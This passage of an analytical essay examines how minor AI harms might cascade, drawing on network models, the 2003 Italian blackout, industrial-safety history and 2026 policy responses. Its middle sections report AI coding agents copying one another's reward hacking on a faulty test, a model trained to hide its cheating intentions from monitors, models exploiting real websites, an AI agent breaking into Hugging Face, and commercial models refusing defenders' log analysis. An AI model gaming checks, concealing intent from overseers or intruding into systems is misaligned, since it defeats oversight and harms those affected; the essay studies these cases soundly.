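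The author also raises a strong objection to the proposal. Pandemics, conflict and climate change already get a lot of attention, whereas by the post's estimate only about 300 technical researchers were working on AI alignment in 2022. The author mostly agrees with it, and calls the belief that extra work on institutional resilience would still be worthwhile "nothing more than an intuition". So even someone who accepts the whole chain of causes may do better to work directly on AI.

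### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route to existential catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't function without people. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms pay people to work, and then have to make what those people want to buy.

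If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers. Strikes would lose their force, and firms would have less reason to care what ordinary consumers want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition could bring all this about without an AI system seeking power or a sudden jump in capabilities, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't.

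People might try to stop this, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems they would use to resist are under pressure too. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them grow richer still.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways the process could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford the necessities of life. The researchers think that the process could plausibly lead to extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

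This is a harder case for Ord's definition than Kasirzadeh's scenario, because there may be no identifiable point of failure. It also calls for different remedies. A more resilient power grid would help a society survive Kasirzadeh's trigger but would do nothing for people whose economy was running smoothly without them. Some later work mixes the two scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a loss of resilience that ends in a critical event, much as Kasirzadeh would, but illustrates it with a scenario in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live.

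Permanence is the hardest part to establish here too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the loss of human influence from the loss of every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues plausibly argue that disempowerment would be permanent because people would already have lost the bargaining power they needed to reverse it, but nobody knows at what point they would lose that power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that even within military AI, no formal framework yet clearly defines the idea, and that people might not detect the decline until they had given up their authority.

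Current chatbot use could be a first step in such a cascade. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output departs from the values people would express without AI, more and more important work could drift away from what people want. The study considers the disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues to be more permanent and pervasive than anything it examines in individual use.

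The most detailed criticism of the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and that they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technological upheavals provoked much opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Countries also differ in their institutions, so the European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States.

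The word "only" is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Jedlička is right that neither scenario explains why the corrections would fail everywhere, but the historical examples don't show that they would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Differences between countries may not last either, since a country that limits AI could fall behind one that doesn't, just as a cautious company could. Resistance makes a steady decline less likely, but it could also make things worse, as in Kasirzadeh's example of protest leading to more surveillance.

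### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or destroying its future. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

The reply shows that a crisis can spread everywhere, but not that it would last forever. The pandemic is an awkward example because economies recovered, partly through the same connections, as countries traded medical supplies and vaccines. A better argument for her view is that a global collapse might leave nobody outside to help, unlike earlier collapses, which left other societies intact.

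The pandemic offers some evidence that damage accumulates. According to *Systemic Cascading Risks*, government stimulus helped economies recover by the end of 2021, but global debt reached 320% of global GDP. A country that borrows heavily to survive one shock has less left to spend on the next, as happened soon afterwards in Sri Lanka. This suggests that shocks can weaken a society, but a weakened society can still rebuild.

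Something else would have to make the collapse permanent. The most likely candidates are a war with engineered pathogens, which could kill nearly everyone, and a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power indefinitely. Both are already on standard lists of existential threats. If the accumulative pathway has to end in one of them, lesser harms matter because they make a known threat more likely, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue. The accumulative pathway would then be less of an alternative to the decisive one than Kasirzadeh suggests.

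### No probabilities and no threshold

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful. She says its complexity is an advantage, because people can learn what to monitor from a realistic picture of how harms interact.

A realistic model isn't much use for monitoring, though, unless it can distinguish a society near collapse from one that only has many problems. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and leaves the values of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper. She writes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that the two are equally likely, and her call for equal attention would roughly require that.

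People often object that each extra step makes a long causal story less likely. *Systemic Cascading Risks* replies that society is a network, so many routes can lead to the same result. An example with invented numbers shows that both points are correct. If a route to global collapse has five steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has about a 3% chance. With 20 independent routes like that, the chance that at least one leads to collapse is about 47%. Real routes share many steps, so the true figure would be lower.

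But more routes to collapse don't make recovery less likely. If only one global collapse in 1,000 would be permanent, the chance of a permanent collapse can't exceed one in 1,000, however many routes there are. The probability of recovery is therefore the most important number missing from Kasirzadeh's argument. Even a small chance of permanent collapse wouldn't be negligible. A one-in-1,000 chance of a collapse that eventually killed everyone would mean 8 million expected deaths among people alive today, the same as the 0.1% extinction risk used earlier to argue for concentrating on the worst outcomes.

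### Which harms count?

Almost any harm can be said to contribute to a cascade. Fraud reduces trust, biased software causes resentment, and both could in principle make a country harder to govern in a crisis. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and says she chose those with the potential for significant systemic impact. She doesn't provide a test that others could use to make the same selection.

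The term "accumulative AI risk" is already spreading. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to harm that develops as people use chatbots repeatedly, and proposes that such risks, like existential ones, deserve sustained attention. It reasonably argues that slow harms get less attention because they are harder to picture than a single disaster. But its definition doesn't require the harm to threaten civilisation, or even to spread beyond the people using the chatbots.

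The hypothesis is also hard to test as stated, because it predicts a downward trend with partial recoveries, which could fit either worsening or improving conditions. A testable version would make a specific prediction, such as that societies with heavier AI disruption take longer to recover from similar shocks. If researchers found no difference in recovery times, that would count against it.

### What Kasirzadeh would have governments do

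Kasirzadeh thinks the two pathways need different kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she favours central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, using existing institutions where possible.

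She joins the two because of the gap between separate lists of risks, which she calls "the risk fragmentation problem". She also expects methods to transfer between the two. For example, concern about social harms first led researchers to develop techniques for explaining AI decisions, and related techniques now help them study whether advanced systems are dangerous.

Sharing information between regulators seems worthwhile even if the accumulative hypothesis is wrong, because it would also help with ordinary failures that spread between sectors. Acting on the information would be harder. A bank regulator can step in when a bank's capital falls below a set level, but Kasirzadeh doesn't propose an equivalent measure for public trust or political stability. And if regulators watched only for signs of collapse, they could miss the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which growth is strong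 and services work well while people gradually lose influence over society.

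## How failures spread through connected systems

Mathematical models of power grids and other networks show how a small failure can spread and become a large one, and which features of a system make that likely.

### How many failures each failure causes

The simplest model is a branching process, in which each failure causes R further failures on average. One failure leads to an average of R failures at the next step, R² at the step after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the cascade always dies out, and the expected total, including the first failure, is

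1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This total rises steeply as R approaches 1. The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting R by a tenth.

| R | Expected total failures | Expected total after cutting R by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |

The same 10% reduction in R has little effect at R = 0.5 but removes more than 90% of the expected failures at R = 0.99. An analyst who can't tell 0.9 from 0.99 could therefore be wrong about the expected damage by a factor of ten.

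At R = 1, very large cascades become surprisingly common. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) reports that the chance of a cascade exceeding a given size falls only with the square root of that size, so cascades a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare. When R is above 1, cascades tend either to stop early or to spread through much of the system.

Engineers can estimate R from outage records. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues studied 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a large North American utility (*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, 2017). They grouped the outages into cascades separated by gaps of at least an hour, then divided each cascade into stages separated by gaps of more than a minute. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended at the first stage. R was 0.28, or about 1.4 outages for each initial one,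 including the initial outage itself.

R was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the others. Part of that difference may come from storms knocking out several lines separately, which the method can't distinguish from one outage causing another. An average over 14 years could also hide much higher values on a few bad days.

### Large cascades need the right number of connections

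A branching process ignores the layout of the network. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each unit, which could be a person, company or machine, has neighbours and a threshold. The unit fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 18%, a unit with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does (20%), but a unit with six survives the first failure (about 17%).

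With that threshold, Watts found that large cascades occur only if units have between about one and about six neighbours on average. With fewer, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and with more, most units have so many neighbours that one failure isn't enough to make them fail too. Similarly, a bank that has lent equally to two firms loses half its loans if one defaults, but a bank with twenty such borrowers loses only 5%.

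A system just inside the upper limit can look very safe. Watts ran 1,000 trials there, and in 999 of them the first failure spread little or not at all. In the other trial the cascade spread through the whole network, although nothing about its first failure distinguished it from the others in advance. A long record of surviving small shocks is therefore weak evidence that such a system will survive the next one.

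Watts's model is limited because it assumes random networks and very small first failures. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* notes that the size of a cascade also depends on how many units fail at the start. Failures also don't always pass between neighbours. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that when a power line fails, its electricity reroutes along every parallel path, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

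### Networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled a pair of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station needs one particular communication node, and that node needs the station's electricity. A station or node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When a station fails, its partner node fails too. Losing that node can cut other nodes off from the communication network, which shuts down their stations, and the process continues until there are no further failures.

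Let k be the average number of links a unit has within its own network. A single random network breaks up when fewer than 1/k of its units survive the initial failures. For two random networks that depend fully on each other, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With four links per unit, a single network breaks up after randomly losing 75% of its units, but two interdependent networks both break up after one of them loses only about 39%.

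The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas a single network's main body shrinks gradually to nothing as more units fail. In the pair with four links per unit, about 31% of units still work just before the limit, and almost none work just after it. An operator who watched only the number of working units would get little warning.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for real grids. The model of the Polish grid that Korkali and colleagues used has about 2.4 links per station. Under the formula, two random networks that sparse would fall apart before anything failed, so something about real grids must protect them. Backup power may be part of that protection. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by several of the researchers who built the model, explains that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough units can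 work without a partner.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues' main example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. According to Swissinfo, it left about 55 million people in Italy without power, some for up to 18 hours. UCTE, the association that coordinated Europe's grid operators, published the official account, *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

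At 03:01, electricity arced from a Swiss high-voltage line to a tree, and the line shut down. Its load moved to other lines, including a second Swiss line that could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes. The operators did not know about this limit. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy did so within ten minutes, but the cut was too small.

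At 03:25 the second line also arced to a tree, probably because it had overheated and sagged. The remaining lines into Italy cut out about 12 seconds later. Italy's own power stations couldn't keep the isolated system stable, and it collapsed after another two and a half minutes.

Buldyrev and colleagues instead write that power station shutdowns disabled parts of an internet network, which then caused more stations to shut down. Their map of Italy's power and communication networks shows a failure spreading back and forth between the two, but Havlin and colleagues describe the same map as a "cartoon of a typical cascade" from the model. UCTE does not include an internet failure among its main reasons for the blackout, which concern the failed attempts to reconnect the first line, the weak response to the overload, electrical instability, and trees near the lines.

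Korkali and colleagues note that grid operators mostly use their own control networks, usually with batteries, rather than the public internet. Communication failures reportedly slowed the repairs, which would have made the blackout longer but not wider. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) accepts that failures passed between the two networks, yet it found the Italian networks robust to total failure, although some parts were very vulnerable. The blackout is good evidence that a small failure can cascade, but it gives little support for the abrupt collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model.

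### Why the first failure is a poor guide

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a common pattern in the major blackouts it analysed: a trivial first event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems, such as equipment already out of service. A list that ranked failures by their immediate damage would put a tree contact near the bottom. The tree contact in Switzerland that set off Italy's 2003 blackout could still have passed almost unnoticed. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts that night to pump water into storage, more than ten times the cut in imports that the Swiss operators requested, and switching off the pumps was the appropriate response.

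The size of the first failure still matters, since in a branching process ten simultaneous failures lead to ten times the expected total of one. But R can easily matter more. Ten failures at R = 0.5 lead to an expected total of 20, while one failure at R = 0.99 leads to an expected total of 100.

The location of the first failures also matters. In Dobson and colleagues' data, when several lines failed at the start, further outages followed in 25% of cases if the lines were in separate parts of the network, but in only 16% if they were connected. Only six of the ten lines most often involved in first failures were also among the ten most often involved in later ones, so a utility that focused on the lines that most often fail first would miss some of the lines that spread outages.

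The direct harm from a minor AI failure is therefore a poor guide to its expected impact, unless the person ranking it also knows something about the system where it happens. This doesn't justify ranking minor failures highly in general, because most of the failures in the utility's records didn't spread.

Connections can also prevent failures. European countries link their grids partly so that they can support one another in an emergency, and Italy's grid collapsed only after it had lost those links. Korkali and colleagues tested this trade-off in simulations of a power grid with a communication network. When power equipment shut down as soon as its communication node failed, more connections between the two networks could make the grid more fragile. In two other versions, one with perfect backup batteries and one with limited ones, more connections made the grid more robust because operators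 could see overloads and adjust supply or demand in time.

### Cheating among AI agents

Teams of AI agents that read one another's work are also connected systems, and researchers can experiment on them in ways they can't on a national grid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. That total counts agents once per round in experiments with several rounds.

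Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written specially for the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, a label showed whether the check had accepted each piece.

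Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no cheating to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In two other OpenAI models, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% (GPT-4.1) and from 17% to 58% (gpt-5.6-terra). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But how the models compare may depend on the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

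Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the earlier cheat, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from the honest agents kept the share at 12% after three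 rounds.

Copying can't explain all of the cheating in the networks. Only six agents per network could see the planted agent's code at first, but about 21 of the 191 remaining agents (11%) cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with 0% when the record was empty. So the test itself was probably a common cause of much of the early cheating, just as a storm can bring down several power lines that have no effect on one another.

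On a second problem in the network experiment, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it's unclear from these results how often such a cascade would start in ordinary use. Still, the experiments show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they'll cheat in a team.

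### AI systems that make the same mistakes

AI systems can also fail together without influencing one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them.

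Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what this could do to financial markets. They asked seven models to trade in 64 scenarios, then removed the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more alike among more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

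A large number of traders doesn't cancel out errors that they share. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's unexplained behaviour, and ρ the average correlation between traders. The variance of the average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same. In this experiment the second term was 0.010 and the total variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of models would only reduce the variance by about half.

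Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, their similarity steadied the market, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their share grew. In another version, every AI trader received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Their similarity then made the price errors grow with their share, reaching five to seven times the baseline in a market with only AI traders.

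This was a severe test, because the false commentary was unanimous and each market contained only one family of AI models. Real traders use more varied methods and sources. But *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system whose agents use 21 different methods to build portfolios, warns that a shared language model could turn this apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from different families and adding methods that don't use a language model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that mixing families will work less well as models improve.

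Correlation between failures matters for ranking risks even though it doesn't change the expected number of failures. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether the banks fail separately or together. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 100 billion billion. If they all rely on the same AI model, and an error in it would bring them all down, the chance is 1%. A country that could absorb one bank failure but not ten is in much more danger in the second case. Ord's doubt about double catastrophes was strongest for independent events, and the evidence on shared errors gives some reason to think AI failures won't be independent.

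### The outages of November 2026

People can easily mistake a cluster of failures for a cascade. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article on KSL, describes a week of unusual disruption in the United States and beyond. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

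Officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. One writer quoted in The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* said the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". That is more plausible than it may sound, because if major outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, about one year in six would still include a calendar week with five or more.

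AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one outage. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching was why some of the National Security Agency's systems had not restarted as expected. The agency said its network had gone down during routine maintenance.

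If Clayton is right, this is more like the shared errors in trading than a chain of failures. AI finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, they all change their systems at about the same time, and some of those changes go wrong. Leaving the flaws in place could be worse, because attackers can use AI to find them too. So minor outages could increase while the risk of a serious attack falls, and an analyst who counted only the outages would wrongly conclude that the risk was rising.

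### How far these cases are from an existential catastrophe

The Italian blackout was by far the largest real cascade among these cases, and engineers had restored power to the whole country by 21:40 the same day. Vaid's agents cheated on programming exercises, and the AI traders failed in a simulation. Nobody has observed an AI failure that spread through power, finance, healthcare and government at once, as Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario requires.

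The network models can't fill this gap because they leave out repair, which mostly determines the chance of a permanent collapse. In Watts's model a failed unit stays failed, and Buldyrev and colleagues remove failed units for good. The models can help explain how a whole network might go down, but not whether it would stay down.

A collapse would last only if the cascade destroyed the means of repair faster than people could replace them. Power grids have a mild form of this problem, because many power stations need electricity from outside to start up. UCTE concluded that Italy might have recovered sooner if more stations had been able to start on their own. AI could create a similar problem if engineers, banks and emergency services all came to rely on similar models, since one fault could then disable both the services and the people trying to restore them. Even then, a very bad blackout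 would become an existential catastrophe only if the fault stopped people everywhere from making repairs by other means for years.

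## Whether preventing small failures prevents large ones

The argument that lesser AI harms matter because they can cascade into catastrophe depends on whether fixing minor faults makes a catastrophe less likely. AI's record is too short to settle this, but mines, refineries and nuclear plants have decades of records on small and large accidents.

### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded from about 50,000 workplace incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle, with the harmless incidents at the base. Many of them took it to mean that halving the minor accidents would roughly halve the major ones.

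Preventing small accidents prevents large ones only if both have the same causes. Handing out gloves in a warehouse may halve the number of cut fingers without changing the chance that a forklift kills someone. There would then be fewer minor injuries for each death.

The ratio itself is doubtful too. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich revised it in later editions of his book without explaining why. The article also reports that in the late 1980s Taubitz, General Motors' global safety director, noticed that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. He had trouble persuading senior managers because the industry widely believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths as well.

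Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used data on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine that had more lesser incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death, with and without controls for hours worked and the other kinds of incident.

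| Lesser incident | On its own | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the effect in the first column comes from mine size, because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. The column therefore supports Heinrich less strongly than it appears to. With the controls, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but events that injured nobody still did. Ten more of these events were associated with about 22% higher odds of a death the following year.

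This makes more sense given that the injury-free events US mines have to report include roof falls, gas ignitions and fires, any of which could easily have killed someone. The results suggest that managers should sort minor incidents by how badly they could have ended. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up on US mines, also found, with significant caveats, that lesser incidents can predict deaths.

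Small failures can predict large ones without causing them, so preventing the small ones may not prevent the large ones. A badly run mine may have both more roof falls and more deaths. Its managers could lower the recorded number of roof falls by discouraging people from reporting them, which would make nobody safer.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review of safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker, carried out the review and published its report in 2007.

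The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other faults that can lead to fires and explosions. BP had emphasised personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. The panel found that BP mistook this improvement for a sign that its major hazards were under control.

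A refinery's injury figures can improve because better footwear and handrails prevent falls, even while its alarms and relief valves go uninspected. The panel found that BP's safety system did not ensure timely compliance with the company's own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. BP had more relevant warnings than the injury figures, including two other fatal incidents at Texas City in 2004.

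Head office had also sent the refineries so many well-intentioned initiatives that staff were overloaded, and the panel thought this "initiative overload" might have undermined process safety. So attention to lesser problems can have drawbacks even when each project is sensible. But the panel's terms of reference excluded the cause of the explosion. Its report is good evidence that low injury rates gave BP false confidence, but much weaker evidence that work on injuries made the explosion more likely. The Chemical Safety Board blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP, and told the company to find new indicators of safety.

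An AI developer could make the same mistake. If its chatbot gives fewer offensive answers every year, that's an improvement, but it provides very little evidence about whether the company's AI agents would break out of a test environment.

### When small and large accidents share a cause

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how the same pressures can produce both harmless shortcuts and disasters. In his account, an organisation works within three limits, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can manage, or its operations become unsafe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the organisation towards the third.

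Most shortcuts do no visible harm because other safeguards still work, so nobody gets a clear signal to stop. The safeguards weaken one after another until an ordinary mistake causes a disaster. Rasmussen thought that preventing that mistake would probably only delay the accident until another mistake triggered it. The Baker Panel described a similar decline, in which people grow complacent after a long period without an accident and "can forget to be afraid."

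If drift is the problem, counting and correcting individual errors helps only a little. Restoring the safeguards or reducing the pressure that weakens them helps more. For AI, that pressure includes competition between developers, which could lead a company to shorten its tests many times before anything serious goes wrong.

Nuclear regulators systematically look for accident precursors, meaning events that could have become serious accidents if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that a real event at a reactor would have damaged the core, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000. Because the estimate covers only core damage, a failed backup pump that hurt nobody could score highly, while a worker's broken wrist would score zero.

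The Three Mile Island accident had a close precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

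The small failure at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the large one at Three Mile Island clearly shared a cause. A new valve at Davis-Besse could have prevented the first but would not have prevented the second. Clear instructions to every plant with the same reactor design might well have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the manufacturer had asked for such instructions, but they did not reach the operators there.

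### When preventing small failures backfires

Suppressing forest fires is the standard example of prevention that makes things worse. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of controlling every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent small fires had cleared brush and young trees. Decades of firefighting let this fuel build up, so later fires burned hotter and reached the tops of mature trees.

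The effect isn't universal even among forests. In high, cool forests, severe fires naturally come a century or more apart, so firefighting has changed the fuel much less. Hotter and drier weather also explains part of the increase in severe fires. Preventing small events adds to the danger of large ones only when the small events would have used up something the large ones need.

Most AI incidents don't seem to work like that. An agent that cheats on a test doesn't use up its tendency to cheat, and in Vaid's experiments, when one agent's cheat was accepted, other agents copied it. The comparison fits better when prevention hides a problem. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about its intention, so the people monitoring it lost their best warning.

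Safeguards can also hinder recovery. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own internal hacking tests, run with reduced safeguards. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models, along with a vetted backup for defenders.

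### Warning shots

Prevention could also backfire by removing a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that prompts people to guard against something worse. For example, if an AI-enabled attack killed 1,000 people and the response lowered the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.9%, the response would prevent 8 million expected deaths among people alive today. On these invented figures, preventing the attack would do far more harm than good.

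Extinction would kill so many more people that lowering its probability by one in 8 million would be enough to offset the 1,000 deaths. But nobody can predict the political effects of an attack that precisely, and a bad response could just as easily raise the risk by that amount. Repeated harm may also come to seem normal, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The argument is therefore a very poor reason to let people die, though it is a good reason to study how governments and companies respond to warnings.

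In 2026 a demonstration was enough to get a response from the US government. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that it could far outpace people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order required agencies to issue new directives on protecting critical systems and to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to others.

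The order was a real but limited change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone. Earlier drafts had a 90-day period, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The final order bars agencies from using it to require government approval of models. Its opening paragraph attributes American leadership in AI partly to the refusal of "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

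The order came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have been a response to it. Later actions can be, at least in part:

- **Voluntary commitments:** On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An executive order signed the same day put no duties on companies and mainly told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains.
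- **Company decisions:** Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that its models had exploited flaws in real websites, as Infobae's *Google alerta sobre los ataques de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports.
- **Investigations:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The European Commission's AI Office also requested information from both companies, which could face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, as Liu (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告*, reports.
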